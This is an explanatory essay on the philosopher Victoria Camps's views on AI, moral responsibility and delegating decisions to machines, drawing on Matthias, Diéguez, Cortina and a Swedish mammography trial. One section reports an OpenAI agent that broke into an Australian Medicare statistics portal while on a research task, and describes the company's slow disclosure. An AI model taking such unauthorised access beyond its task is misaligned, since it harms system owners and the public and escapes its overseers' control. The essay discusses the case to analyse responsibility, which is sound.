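# Victoria Camps on artificial intelligence, human responsibility and the limits of delegating decisions to machines

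## Who is Victoria Camps, and what has she said about artificial intelligence?

Victoria Camps (born in Barcelona in 1941) is a Spanish moral philosopher who has spent half a century applying ethics to politics, education and medicine. Her views on artificial intelligence (AI) appear in one prologue and a couple of interviews rather than a treatise, and they rest on books about virtue, freedom and public life that she wrote long before. Most of these remarks concern delegation, which means letting a machine settle a question rather than using its output as one input to a person's decision. Camps welcomes AI as a tool, but she holds that people cannot hand over to it responsibility for what they do.

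Camps came to the topic from a university career and a good deal of committee work. According to the profile in *Bioethics must, above all, be interdisciplinary* (2024), an interview from the online university Universitat Oberta de Catalunya (UOC), she has been a professor of philosophy since 1972, took her doctorate at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona in 1975 and became full professor of ethics in 1986. She was vice-rector of the Autònoma from 1990 to 1993. Some Spanish publications, including the newspaper El Diario Montañés (2021), place her chair at the University of Barcelona, a different institution. The Fundació Víctor Grífols i Lucas' conference programme, *Programa 2022* (2022), places it at the Autònoma, as UOC does, and is probably right because Camps presides over that foundation.

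She served one term in the Senate, the upper house of the Spanish parliament, from 1993 to 1996, representing the Socialists' Party of Catalonia. She told El Diario Montañés that she considered it a privilege but saw little for her to do there, in a chamber that had still not found its function. She later joined the Council of State, which advises the Spanish government on draft laws and other legal questions. She was a permanent member in 2020 and 2021 and had left by late 2025.

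Her main post in medicine has been president of the Fundació Víctor Grífols i Lucas, a Barcelona foundation that promotes bioethics (the ethics of medicine and the life sciences). UOC's profile dates her presidency to 1998, and the foundation's *Salut mental i societat* still listed her as president in July 2025. She has also headed the bioethics committees of Catalonia and of Spain.

### The texts on AI

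Camps was thinking about digital technology before she wrote about AI. By October 2019 she sat on the steering council of the Fundación Pablo VI's standing seminar "The Digital Footprint: Servitude or Service?" In Fundación Pablo VI's *El COVID nos ha hecho ver de forma cruda y brutal nuestros errores* (2020), an interview from the first Covid lockdown, she called technology a blessing for people shut in at home. She added that the right to privacy had practically disappeared. She thought it was probably good for the state to hold people's data to protect health, provided that strict controls kept anyone from using it to discriminate. Her later remarks on AI similarly welcome the technology with a condition attached.

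Her first text on AI itself, and still her most substantial, is the prologue to *En què pensen els robots?* ("What Do Robots Think About?"), a book for schools by Júlia Martín Badia and Pau Valls Murtra. The first Catalan edition came out in March 2022, according to Pagès Editors' *Guia de lectura. En què pensen els robots?*. The book is a dialogue between two fictional secondary-school teachers. Anna teaches philosophy and Roger teaches technology. Both authors come from Camps's professional circle. Martín has a doctorate in bioethics, and Valls, who wrote his thesis on the ethics of AI, works at the Grífols Foundation.

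The prologue also opens the Spanish edition from Editorial Milenio, where it fills seven small pages. Perhaps a third of it concerns AI, and the rest is about teaching, mobile phones, social networks and why philosophy should deal with ordinary life. The prologue contains most of the claims about AI that anyone would cite Camps for: that algorithms do not think, that robots have no dignity, and that humans must answer for what machines do. She is introducing someone else's book to teachers and teenagers, and she states each claim in a sentence or two without answering objections.

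In July 2022 the Grífols Foundation devoted its annual Josep Egozcue Lectures to AI in health. The announcement, Fundació Víctor Grífols i Lucas' *Artificial intelligence in health* (2022), listed Camps first among the people invited to discuss matters such as the safety of diagnostic algorithms and who is responsible for errors, but it is not a statement of her views. She is not on the list of speakers in Fundació Víctor Grífols i Lucas' *Panel discussion, Josep Egozcue Lectures* (2022), and she has no chapter in the volume that came out of the event, *Inteligencia artificial en salud* (Ibern, Farmer and colleagues, 2023). ChatGPT produced part of that volume's preface, including a passage on responsibility. Camps's recorded lecture of February 2025, in the foundation's video archive (Fundació Víctor Grífols i Lucas, 2025), was on bioethics for citizens.

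The UOC interview of October 2024 is the only item almost entirely about AI. Before speaking at a conference on the ethics of digital health, Camps gave eleven short answers on privacy, medical data, the role of doctors and the regulation of AI. She said she was no health expert and was speaking partly as a patient.

The latest known item is a long interview with Camps by the journalist Lola Delgado, which the magazine *Telos* printed a year later, in November 2025, as *La inteligencia artificial nos ayuda, pero también limita nuestra libertad* ("Artificial intelligence helps us, but it also limits our freedom"). Despite the headline, only one of the fifteen questions is mainly about AI. The others deal with distrust of politics, loneliness, desire, free speech and the education of the young.

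All of Camps's remarks on AI would fit on a few printed pages, so anyone describing her position has to fill gaps from her general ethics. This is legitimate, since she plainly draws on that ethics herself, but the resulting inferences about what she would say deserve less confidence than her own words.

### Character, and people as ends

Camps starts from the view, held in virtue ethics since Aristotle, that good conduct comes mainly from good character, and less from following rules or calculating outcomes. Aristotle thought people form their character by habit. They become just by doing just things, much as they learn an instrument by playing it, and in time they come to want the right thing and to recognise it in a particular case. Camps likes his remark that everybody knows how to get angry, but that it is hard to do it well and for the right cause.

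In *Virtudes públicas* ("Public Virtues", 1990) she carried this idea from private life into citizenship. On her view, a democracy needs solidarity, responsibility and tolerance in its citizens as well as good laws, because it depends on people to apply those laws. In an interview about equality between women and men (Artiles Gaillard, 2020, *La pobreza no concita adhesión sentimental*), she pointed out that changing legislation doesn't in itself change attitudes. People still have to want to put the legal norms into practice and to interpret them well, and she sees the virtues as necessary for this. She told Delgado more bluntly that having an ethical code "solves nothing", and that practising it is harder than writing it. Companies and governments have produced many codes of AI ethics, and her remark seems to apply directly to them, though she was talking about values in general.

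Camps draws on Immanuel Kant for firmer guidance than virtue ethics, which is often criticized for offering little. Telling a hospital manager or a software firm to be virtuous, for example, does not tell them which systems they shouldn't build. Kant's principle, one version of his categorical imperative, is that we must always treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, as an end and never merely as a means. This rules out using people as if their own purposes didn't count. A patient can still use a doctor as a means to getting well, because the doctor has agreed to the arrangement and it serves purposes of her own.

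Camps told UOC that the control of dangerous or useless applications of AI should always follow this principle. In the prologue she applies it both to what people do with algorithms and to "what algorithms do with us", which she thinks is more important.

The first direction concerns people who use AI on other people. Camps denies that robots have dignity, so nobody wrongs an algorithm by exploiting it. The possible victims are the people it is used on. When UOC asks which uses worry her most, she names breaches of privacy, discrimination, inequity and the unscrupulous production of fake news.

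Her example of the second direction is an ordinary Google search. The user pays nothing for the answer, but the search gives the company personal data, which it uses to offer the user more things and to create more needs. Camps argues that the service therefore only appears to be free, and that the influence is so subtle that people who do not know how digital companies make money fail to notice it. She gave UOC a similar example of a platform that records which television series she likes, builds a profile of her and uses it in its own interest without asking her permission.

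Camps's examples suggest that companies treat people as means, and the algorithm is how they do it. This is a better reading than the literal one, in which the algorithm itself treats people as means. The literal reading does not fit with the rest of what Camps says, because something that does not think has no ends and so cannot use anyone as a means to them. The better reading also correctly treats Kant's principle as a demand on persons. But if a system changes what people want without anyone having intended that effect, it is hard to find the person who broke the principle.

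One might also object that Google's users get something they value, so the company does not treat them *merely* as means. Camps partly concedes this when she says that such services are a great help, though they charge amply for it. Her argument rests on the concealment. On a Kantian view, people can share in an arrangement only if they know what it is, which is why deceiving someone is a standard example of using them. Her complaint is therefore strong where the business model is hidden, but weaker where users understand and accept the trade. Her statement that the platform does not ask permission is probably too simple, since most platforms get users to accept some terms, but it holds up better as a point about whether that acceptance is informed.

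Both directions rest on autonomy, a person's capacity to reflect, choose and govern their own conduct. Camps writes in the prologue that individual autonomy, together with the capacity to live with others, defines human beings. She also quotes Martín and Valls, who tie intelligence to an autonomy based on reflection, reasoning and free choice, and contrast this with merely repeating learned steps. She then asks who takes the trouble to reason when dealing with machines.

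Autonomy in this sense is compatible with needing other people. Camps told El Diario Montañés that the pandemic showed people are less autonomous than they had supposed and need one another. An autonomous person may therefore rely on doctors, friends and presumably software. Camps objects only when people stop reflecting on what they are doing. The same idea connects the Aristotelian and Kantian halves of her ethics, at least on a sympathetic reading. Kant's principle explains why a person's capacity to choose deserves respect, and the virtues are the habits that make someone good at choosing.

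### AI as progress

Camps also sees benefits in AI. She told Delgado that it is progress for humanity, that it calculates much faster than people and that it can be very beneficial in medical diagnosis and treatment. She told UOC that it could also streamline consultations, help disabled patients to move about and give old people online tools that make them feel safer, adding that "at least those should be the goals."

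Camps dismisses stories about robot rebellions. She writes in the prologue that dystopian futures are science fiction and distract people from the here and now. She acknowledges that nobody knows how the technology will evolve, but says that if people act prudently, they will not let it eliminate them from the planet. Her reassurance therefore depends on people acting prudently, and anyone worried about catastrophe would say that the whole dispute is about whether they will. In 2024, her calm also relied on the belief that AI had so far only done what people program it to do. This was already a poor description of systems that learn from data, because their developers do not write out the systems' behaviour step by step and cannot always predict it.

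Camps holds as a general rule that technology is never contemptible in itself and that the harm comes from how people use it. In the UOC interview she identifies the danger more precisely as use "without limits", which can harm people instead of serving them. The rule is sensible as far as it goes, and it gives ethics the task of telling good uses from bad ones. But the Pagès Editors reading guide for the book that Camps introduces explicitly rejects it. According to the guide, technology is not simply an instrument open to good or bad use, because it also creates new ways of working and cooperating, and it now determines ends as well as supplying means.

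Camps comes close to agreeing. She notes in the prologue that the printing press, the train and the telephone shaped how people live, and she complained to Delgado that AI imposes a way of doing things, as when a website makes people search in a particular way. A user can do nothing wrong there and still lose some freedom, because the designers have already decided how the search works. So "use" has to cover the decisions of those who build and sell these systems as well as the habits of their users. Her complaints about the business methods of digital companies suggest she would accept this wider meaning.

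Camps argues that human beings always remain responsible for what machines do. She also holds that some decisions call for human judgement, which machines cannot supply however efficiently they calculate. In her view, people who let machines choose for them risk losing the autonomy that makes an ethical life possible.

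## Why does Camps hold that responsibility stays with people?

Camps argues for human responsibility in two short passages of the prologue to *En què pensen els robots?*, one about halfway through and the other in its closing lines. Together they give roughly this argument:

1. Algorithms do not think, and however much they advance they will never be conscious.
2. Only the people who design algorithms can evaluate what may come of using them, or of replacing humans with robots.
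3. Autonomy can remain the individual's most prized value only if responsibility goes with it.
4. Machines will never have that responsibility.
5. Human beings must therefore answer for what machines do, "if we do not want to stop being what we are".

The "therefore" is a charitable addition. The Spanish text has the last two steps in reverse order: machines will never have responsibility *ya que* ("since") we are the ones who must answer for what they do. This is strange logic, because a duty that falls on people cannot explain why machines lack responsibility. It makes better sense as an insistence that responsibility belongs to people, who should not try to give it away.

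Responsibility here means moral responsibility, or having to answer for an action and being open to fair praise or blame for it. A falling branch can cause an injury without being responsible in this sense. Legal liability is also different, since a court can make a company pay for harm even if nobody in the company was to blame. Antonio Diéguez, a philosopher of science at the University of Málaga, draws the same distinctions in *¿Pueden ser responsables las máquinas?* ("Can Machines Be Responsible?", 2023). He notes that the law could in principle treat robots as liable, much as it treats companies. Doing so would not settle whether robots can be morally responsible.

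Camps tied responsibility to autonomy long before she wrote about AI. In *Virtudes públicas* she connects it with a person's freedom and with the ability to make commitments to others and answer to them. On this view responsibility is a relation between people, in which one owes the other an answer when asked. She also counts it as a virtue, a habit that people can have to a greater or lesser degree. Someone can be to blame for a harm and still lack the virtue, for instance by hiding behind a procedure. She would probably say the same of someone who hides behind an algorithm, though this is an inference.

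### Two claims in one sentence

At the end of the prologue, Camps does not distinguish the claim that machines cannot be responsible from the claim that people ought to answer for what machines do. Someone could accept the first and reject the second. Lightning cannot be responsible for a fire, for example, and usually no person is either. To infer the second claim from the first, Camps would need to assume that somebody is responsible for every harm, which is false.

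Her last clause gives a separate reason. If autonomy is part of what defines human beings, as she holds, and has to come with responsibility, then people who deny responsibility for what their machines do are giving up part of what makes them human. This argument doesn't depend on what machines are like, so it supports the second claim.

The argument has two weaknesses. First, "We, human beings" includes everybody, so a person harmed by a machine still doesn't know whom to complain to. Second, the argument explains why taking responsibility is good for the person who takes it, but doesn't show that blaming that person is fair. An engineer might agree that a decent person owns up to her actions and still deny that the machine's behaviour was her action.

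### Could a machine be responsible?

Camps says that machines will never be conscious, but gives no argument for this. She defines consciousness as knowing how to step back from events, and even from oneself, to evaluate and judge what one does. This sounds more like reflection than feeling, which makes "never" harder to defend, because a language model can already go back over its own answer, find a mistake and correct it. Camps would presumably reply that this isn't really judging. In the prologue she only hints at what is missing, when she writes that algorithms, unlike people, do not react to a reality that affects them.

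Diéguez develops the hint with an argument from the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who calls algorithms "moral zombies". They feel nothing, have no moral emotions and cannot form values or act on them, so she concludes that they are not moral agents, however independently they operate. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders had argued the opposite in 2004. Under their "mind-less morality", anything that causes moral good or evil is a moral agent and can be accountable for it, even if it has no mind and is not responsible in the full sense.

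Diéguez sides with Véliz and suspects that Floridi and Sanders's notion is closer to law than to morality. He seems right. People can repair a harmful system or switch it off, but he asks whether this would differ from fixing the worn brakes of a car that has run someone over. A chatbot can produce an apology on request, which suggests that the words alone are not enough.

He is more cautious than Camps about the future. He thinks it quite possible that machines will never be conscious, and he ties pleasure and pain to the physiology of a living body. But he grants that a machine able to suffer and to deliberate about moral reasons would have a good claim to be a moral agent. Functionalists, who define a mental state by what it does rather than what it is made of, see no reason in principle why a computer couldn't have one.

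Pau Valls Murtra, co-author of the book that Camps introduces, disputes functionalism in his doctoral thesis, *Reflexions ontològiques, epistemològiques i ètiques sobre la intel·ligència artificial* (2024). He argues that computing inherited a model of human thought from logic, and that because a model is never the same as what it represents, no AI will be indistinguishable from human thinking in every respect. That may be right, but it would only show that a machine's mind differed from ours, and a different mind might still be conscious.

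Camps's "never" is therefore a contested premise, but for today's systems she needs only the weaker claim that they are not responsible agents. Even if a future machine were one, the people who deployed it would not automatically be relieved of responsibility, just as a newspaper answers for what its journalists publish although they are conscious and responsible themselves.

### The responsibility gap

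Andreas Matthias raises a more serious difficulty for the claim that people ought to answer. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), he argues that machines that learn can cause harm for which no person meets the conditions for blame. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only if they had control, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among alternatives.

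An operator who runs an ordinary machine as its manual describes has control of it and accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does not behave as the manual describes, the manufacturer is responsible. A learning machine disrupts this division of responsibility because its behaviour keeps changing in response to its surroundings. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that learns the building's traffic patterns and one day leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will become as short as possible on average, but could not have predicted this failure. Because the lift learns by trial and error, it will inevitably make some errors.

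Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to blame the manufacturer or the operator, and he thinks giving up such machines is unrealistic. Society already handles accidents that are nobody's fault by spreading the cost through taxes and insurance. But he worries that a growing class of harms with no one to blame threatens both ordinary morality and liability law.

The argument is strong against blaming people for the particular thing a machine did, but much weaker against blaming them for putting the machine to work. Matthias allows in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warning of the dangers. He sets this aside as "a different point", but it is arguably the main one. We blame a drunk driver for taking a risk, even though he doesn't know whom he will hit, or whether he will hit anyone. Matthias also dismisses statistics about a machine's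 reliability because they don't guarantee that it won't make errors. Yet knowing roughly how often a machine fails, and how badly, can help someone a lot in deciding whether to release it.

There are three main replies to Matthias:

- **Shared responsibility.** Many people contribute to what a system does, so they may be responsible together even if no one of them had control. Diéguez takes this line on autonomous weapons, against the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argued that nobody could justly be held responsible for what they do. Diéguez includes the engineers who design the weapons, the soldiers who use them and the politicians who approve them. He compares them to the adults who train child soldiers and send them to war, and who are responsible without directly controlling what the children do. The trouble is that a responsibility with many owners is easy to pass on. Blázquez Ruiz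 (2022), in *La paradoja de la transparencia en la IA*, notes that data go through many hands, which makes their trail hard to follow, and that responsibility tends to become diluted.
- **Responsibility accepted in advance.** Whoever puts a system into use undertakes to answer for what it does, including what they could not foresee. This extends Matthias's own remark about operators, who accept responsibility by switching the machine on. The obvious problem is that a company may decline to accept it, or may accept it in words that cost nothing. Diéguez says of weapons makers that the point is to establish who is responsible "whether they accept it or not". So the better version of this reply treats the act of deploying a system as the acceptance.
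- **Legal liability without blame.** The law can make a company compensate victims without anyone proving fault, as it often does with defective products. Matthias mostly discusses moral and legal responsibility together, which makes his gap look wider than it is, because this reply can close the legal half. It leaves the moral half open. The victim gets paid, and nobody has to explain anything.

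Camps does not discuss the gap or any of these replies, but responsibility accepted in advance fits her wording best. She writes that we must *responder de lo que hagan las máquinas*, or answer for what machines do, and the subjunctive *hagan* covers whatever they may do, whether or not anyone expected it. Matthias notes that calling a person responsible can mean either that she should be able to explain herself or that others can fairly react to her with, for example, resentment or praise. Camps's verb suggests the first meaning. People can owe an explanation for an event, and some attempt to put things right, even when it would be unfair to resent them for it.

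Shared responsibility fits her use of "we", but it doesn't identify who should take responsibility. Compensation without blame is compatible with her view but falls well short of it, because an insurer can pay without anyone exercising a virtue.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a program that pursues a task through many steps on its own, hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent's task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to the portal, which is run by the agency Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

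OpenAI told the agency that the model had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

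This closely fits the kind of case Matthias describes. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, asks who, if anyone, is morally responsible when an autonomous system directly causes a harm that nobody foresaw. The agent directly caused the break-in. OpenAI's staff contributed by training the model and letting it run with access to outside websites, and the hole in the portal made the break-in possible. None of this shows that anyone deserves blame. Reading up on medical spending is an innocent task, and OpenAI has said that the incident was unintentional.

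People at OpenAI can be responsible for the attack even though probably nobody there could have predicted that the agent would target this portal on this date. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) relays the company's explanation that the breach happened during training, on an internal model without the safeguards it applies to its public products. A company that builds such safeguards knows that its models may misbehave without them. It is therefore fair to ask what human decisions allowed this model to reach other people's servers and left nothing to stop it after its failed attempt on the first agency.

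Responsibility for the delay is easier to assign, because no machine was involved. By 12 August OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally, after a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. The company did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, almost twelve weeks after the breach, when it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff first noticed the email the following afternoon. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator nine days after the email was sent. People knew what had happened and were slow to report it or pass it on, so there is no responsibility gap for the delay, however large the gap may be for the break-in.

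So OpenAI must answer for the break-in and its own silence, and Services Australia for the hole in its portal. OpenAI has partly accepted this. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it apologises for the unauthorised access and for its response, and promises to "take accountability" by helping to work out how developers and governments should disclose such incidents. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. But Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, pointed out that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was absent.

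The absence bears on a point Camps leaves open. She says *human beings* must answer, and a company is not a human being. If responsibility is a virtue, an apology in the name of "we" does not fully discharge it, and particular people have to explain what they decided. The law can punish a company without such an explanation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), an Australian government review put forward a "failure to prevent" offence as one option. Such offences generally punish an organisation for failing to take proper precautions, so prosecutors need not show that anyone in charge intended the harm.

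### Doing only what people program

Camps told UOC in October 2024 that AI had so far done only what people program it to do. If that were true, there would be no responsibility gap. Matthias says that in conventional programming every error is the programmer's, because the programmer wrote each instruction and can check it. Nobody wrote an instruction to break into Medicare, so this reasoning does not cover that case.

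Developers write some conventional code, which sets up a network with a huge number of adjustable values, called weights, and a procedure for adjusting them. To make a language model, they first have the network predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. After each guess, the procedure shifts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely. Later the model attempts tasks and receives scores, and the procedure strengthens whatever led to high ones. No one wrote down the rules of the resulting system, and no one can simply read them off from the weights. Matthias already described networks of this general kind in 2004, and pointed out that they can learn distinctions for which their trainers could not write an algorithm.

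One could defend Camps's remark by taking "program" loosely, since people still choose the data, the tasks and the scoring, and those choices matter a good deal for responsibility. But people can choose how to train a system without knowing what it will do, so the remark, read this way, offers little reassurance.

She added that AI has no awareness or feelings, "so it cannot be very creative". A counterexample comes from mathematics. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether *n* variables can be set to true or false so that a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them, all hold. Trying every combination takes about $2^n$ steps, a number that doubles with each new variable. Faster methods existed, but computer scientists widely assumed that the time must always grow like $2^{cn}$ for some fixed number *c* above zero. Many other results relied on this assumption, which is called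 the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it with an algorithm whose running-time exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October 2026 with no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation, and a computer can check the result using a proof written in the formal language Lean.

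Camps was speaking two years earlier and said "so far", so the result does not show that she was wrong about the AI of 2024. It does undermine her inference that AI is not creative because it lacks feelings. Either the model had feelings, which few people would infer from an algorithm, or something without feelings can produce highly original work. She could still insist that real creativity requires an inner life, but the claim would then be true by definition and no use for predicting what machines can do. A result in mathematics has no bearing on her related remark that AI cannot cope with unforeseen expressions of emotion.

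Without the premise about programming, the second step of the prologue's argument is hard to defend. Designers cannot be the only ones able to evaluate consequences if, as Blázquez Ruiz writes, some algorithms become impenetrable even to their creators. Diéguez concedes that machines are good at foreseeing consequences. Camps can still make the narrower claim that it is up to people to judge whether the consequences are acceptable. Designers have no special authority on that question, and the people a system affects have at least as good a claim to be heard.

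Her conclusion holds up better, because she based it on autonomy and not on programming. But people now answer less often for a faulty instruction and more often for deciding to run a system whose behaviour they could not predict. They therefore have to exercise most of their responsibility before running it, by testing it and limiting what it can access.

People may have to answer for something they didn't do themselves. Diéguez gives the example of a minor who takes his parents' car and wrecks someone else's, and whose parents have to answer for the damage. The same applies to the 3-SAT result, where Anthropic credits its model with finding the algorithm. Even if developers can disclaim the credit for what a model does without them, it doesn't follow that they can disclaim the blame.

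## Which decisions does Camps think need human judgement?

Camps has never listed the decisions that need human judgement. Her ethics suggests that they are those that call for practical judgement, the ability to see what should be done in a particular case where rules do not settle it. The idea comes from Book VI of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle called it *phronesis*, and Camps considers the usual Spanish translation, *prudencia*, not very accurate.

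Aristotle says that nobody deliberates about what cannot be otherwise, so practical judgement concerns things that people can change by acting. In the passage that Amaral (2017) translates in *Ver fazer e fazer ver*, he adds that it must take in particulars as well as general truths, because actions deal with particulars. People with experience and no theory are therefore often better at it than people with theory and no experience. For example, someone who knows that light meats are healthy, but not which meats are light, will cure nobody, while someone who knows only that chicken is healthy might. He also says that the young can be excellent mathematicians and still lack practical judgement, because it takes years of dealing with cases. By the same reasoning, an AI model's proof about 3-SAT is little evidence of how well it would advise a patient.

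Practical judgement also depends on character. Aristotle distinguishes it from cleverness, which is skill at finding the means to any end, so a swindler can be clever. But a greedy or cowardly person misjudges which ends are worth pursuing, and skill at finding means does not correct that mistake.

Camps (2013), in *Breve historia de la ética* ("A Brief History of Ethics"), accepts most of this. She writes that choosing prudently does not mean applying a theory known in advance or a universal rule for all similar cases. A captain is right to throw valuable cargo overboard in a storm, though he would never choose to do so for its own sake. She says prudence means weighing things up and comparing opinions, since there is no science of the right amount of anger or generosity. She warns that it has little to do with caution, the modern sense of the word.

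In *Les virtuts del professional sanitari* (2013), an essay for the bulletin of Catalonia's bioethics committee, Camps applied the idea to medicine. She argued that practical judgement cannot be reduced to formulas, codes or recipes, because every situation is different. She gives the example of Socrates, who accepted his death sentence because he thought a citizen should obey the law, and Aristotle, who fled Athens when he was wanted on a similar charge. Aristotle said he did not wish to give the city a chance to commit a second crime against philosophy. Camps concludes that both men acted prudently. If she is right, some moral questions have no single correct answer on which anyone could train or test a machine.

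In the same essay she says that we have too many principles, and that we ignore them, don't know how to apply them, or wait for somebody to tell us how to apply them without any risk of being wrong. A secular ethics offers no such guarantee. It requires people to take responsibility, which she explains as not delegating the decision, or the guilt, to others. By "others" she presumably meant people, since the essay does not mention AI.

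Camps relies on the same view in her recent interviews. She told UOC that principles need interpreting and can clash, so people from different disciplines should make decisions by deliberating together. When she told Delgado that an ethical code solves nothing unless it is practised, she gave the example of equality of opportunity, which everybody favours while disagreeing about what it requires. She also said that nobody can tell hateful insults from harmless ones without knowing the context. Deliberation helps because a nurse, a lawyer and a surgeon notice different things about the same patient, but it does not replace individual judgement. Following Hannah Arendt, Camps holds that a person should consider other people's opinions and then reach her own judgement.

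No known text by Camps applies practical judgement to algorithms. The prologue in Editorial Milenio's edition speaks of acting "with prudence", but there the phrase may just mean "carefully". Readers therefore have to reconstruct her argument against delegating decisions that need practical judgement. The reconstruction starts from the premise that some decisions need this judgement, which takes experience and good character. Algorithms do not think, in her view, so they have neither, and people should not leave these decisions to them. Camps clearly holds the first premise, about practical judgement, but the step about algorithms is an inference and the easiest part to attack.

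### A patient who refuses treatment

Camps told UOC that principles can clash, and gave the example of how difficult it is to balance a patient's autonomy against the desire to help. She did not develop the example, so here is an invented case. Screening finds a small breast cancer in a 72-year-old woman. Her doctors recommend an operation that would very probably help her, but she refuses because she looks after her husband, who has dementia, and says she cannot leave him.

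Respect for a person's autonomy is a reason to accept her refusal, and the wish to help her is a reason to try to change her mind. Neither principle determines how many conversations are enough or when persuasion becomes bullying.

| Step | What a system could do | What Camps's view leaves to people |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the risks | Predict the likely course with and without surgery | Check that the prediction fits this patient |
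| List the options | Find other treatments, or a later date, or temporary care for the husband | Notice which option speaks to her actual worry |
| Make sure she understands | Explain the operation in plain words, at any hour | Judge whether the refusal is really her own |
| Respond to the refusal | Set out arguments for accepting it and for trying again | Deliberate, and decide how far to press her |
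| Accept or refuse the operation | Answer her questions | The patient decides |

"Human judgement" in the last row means the patient's judgement, not the doctor's. Camps wrote in 2013 that patients must be able to take part in the decisions that affect them, and a competent adult may refuse an operation for reasons her doctors find poor. The doctors then have to decide how to respond. Camps reduces the virtues of a health professional to respect, sincerity, compassion and self-effacement. Self-effacement matters here because a doctor who takes the refusal as a slight on her advice will probably press the patient too hard.

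Practical judgement often means noticing that people have described a choice badly. Here, the most useful step may be realising early that the refusal is about the husband and not about surgery. If a relative could look after him for a week, the conflict might disappear.

Camps also told UOC that people rarely ask whether AI tools do more to help the professional or the patient. A program that drafts a doctor's notes, for instance, saves the doctor time, but it helps the patient only if the doctor spends some of that time talking to her.

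### The Swedish mammography trial

When it announced the 2022 Egozcue Lectures, the Fundació Víctor Grífols i Lucas raised patients' autonomy and confidentiality as well as the safety of diagnostic algorithms. Camps thinks confidentiality is the easiest of these to regulate, since hospitals can encrypt their records. Researchers can measure safety, and the Swedish MASAI trial has done much to measure it in breast screening.

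Gommers and colleagues published the full results, covering about 106,000 women, in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists working with AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% under the usual practice of having two radiologists read every examination.

The software gave radiologists decision support and divided up their work, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. Each examination received a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

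This reduced the reading workload by 44%. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of the women who did not have cancer. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. So the answer to Camps's question here seems to be that the tool helps both radiologists, who have less to read, and women, more of whom learn early that they have cancer.

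Better detection does not settle what a patient should do. Some tumours would never have troubled the woman who has them, and treating those only does harm. The expert panel thinks finding such tumours was not the main effect in Sweden, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But that finding is about a group, and the woman of 72, who now knows she has a tumour, still has to decide about the operation and her husband. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, distinguishes perceptual tasks, where a system flags something in an image, from the open-ended work of diagnosing and planning treatment. It finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, both perceptual tasks.

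Even the perceptual task involves a choice about values. The system needs a threshold above which it flags an image, and a lower threshold catches more cancers but also alarms more healthy women. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of a Google system at 12 sites, where the mix of cases differed from the earlier data and the threshold needed resetting. Setting a threshold means deciding how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one more cancer, which cannot be determined from a mammogram. On Camps's view, this looks like a matter for deliberation, in which the women who attend screening should have a say.

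### Using a system and delegating to it

Adela Cortina, an emeritus professor of ethics at the University of Valencia, has distinguished use from delegation more explicitly than Camps. In *Ética de la inteligencia artificial*, Cortina (2019) sees an "abysmal" difference between using intelligent systems to help make decisions and letting them make decisions that are significant for people's lives. She starts with a 2018 local election in Tokyo in which, by her account, an android called Michihito Matsuda came third with 4,013 votes. If one of the businessmen behind the android had stood for office himself and consulted it, he would have been using it, whereas putting it in charge would have been delegation. She holds that a human must always make the final decision and be able to give reasons for it.

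This does not forbid all delegation, because not every decision is significant. In the Swedish trial, the software's score determined whether one or two radiologists read a woman's images, and nobody reviewed that choice case by case. The decision was delegated, though a radiologist still read every examination. This seems justified, since people chose the rule and then tested it on a very large number of women. But they need to keep testing it, because a software update can change who gets a second reader. A Norwegian comparison found that a newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, against 87.1% for the version used in Sweden.

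A person can sign a decision without having made it. A better test than the signature is whether somebody looked at the case and could have decided otherwise. Cortina retells the story of Sarah Wysocki, a teacher in Washington whom her head, her pupils and their parents all valued highly. The school authorities dismissed her because an algorithm had given her a low score, half of which came from her pupils' results in reading and mathematics. When she asked how the score had come about, the consultancy that built the algorithm could not tell her. People were involved at every stage, but none of them seems to have exercised any judgement about Wysocki.

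Cortina, in *¿Inteligencia artificial comunicativa?*, later argued that algorithms do not make decisions, since they lack consciousness and will. They offer solutions, and human beings have to decide. This seems to conflict with her warning against delegating decisions to algorithms, because nobody can delegate a decision to something that can't make one. The two claims are consistent if delegating means letting an output take effect without deciding anything oneself. Cortina calls this a real temptation, because it lets people avoid responsibility. Camps expresses a similar worry when she talks about not delegating the decision or the guilt, but the argument about algorithms is Cortina's.

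### If people judge badly

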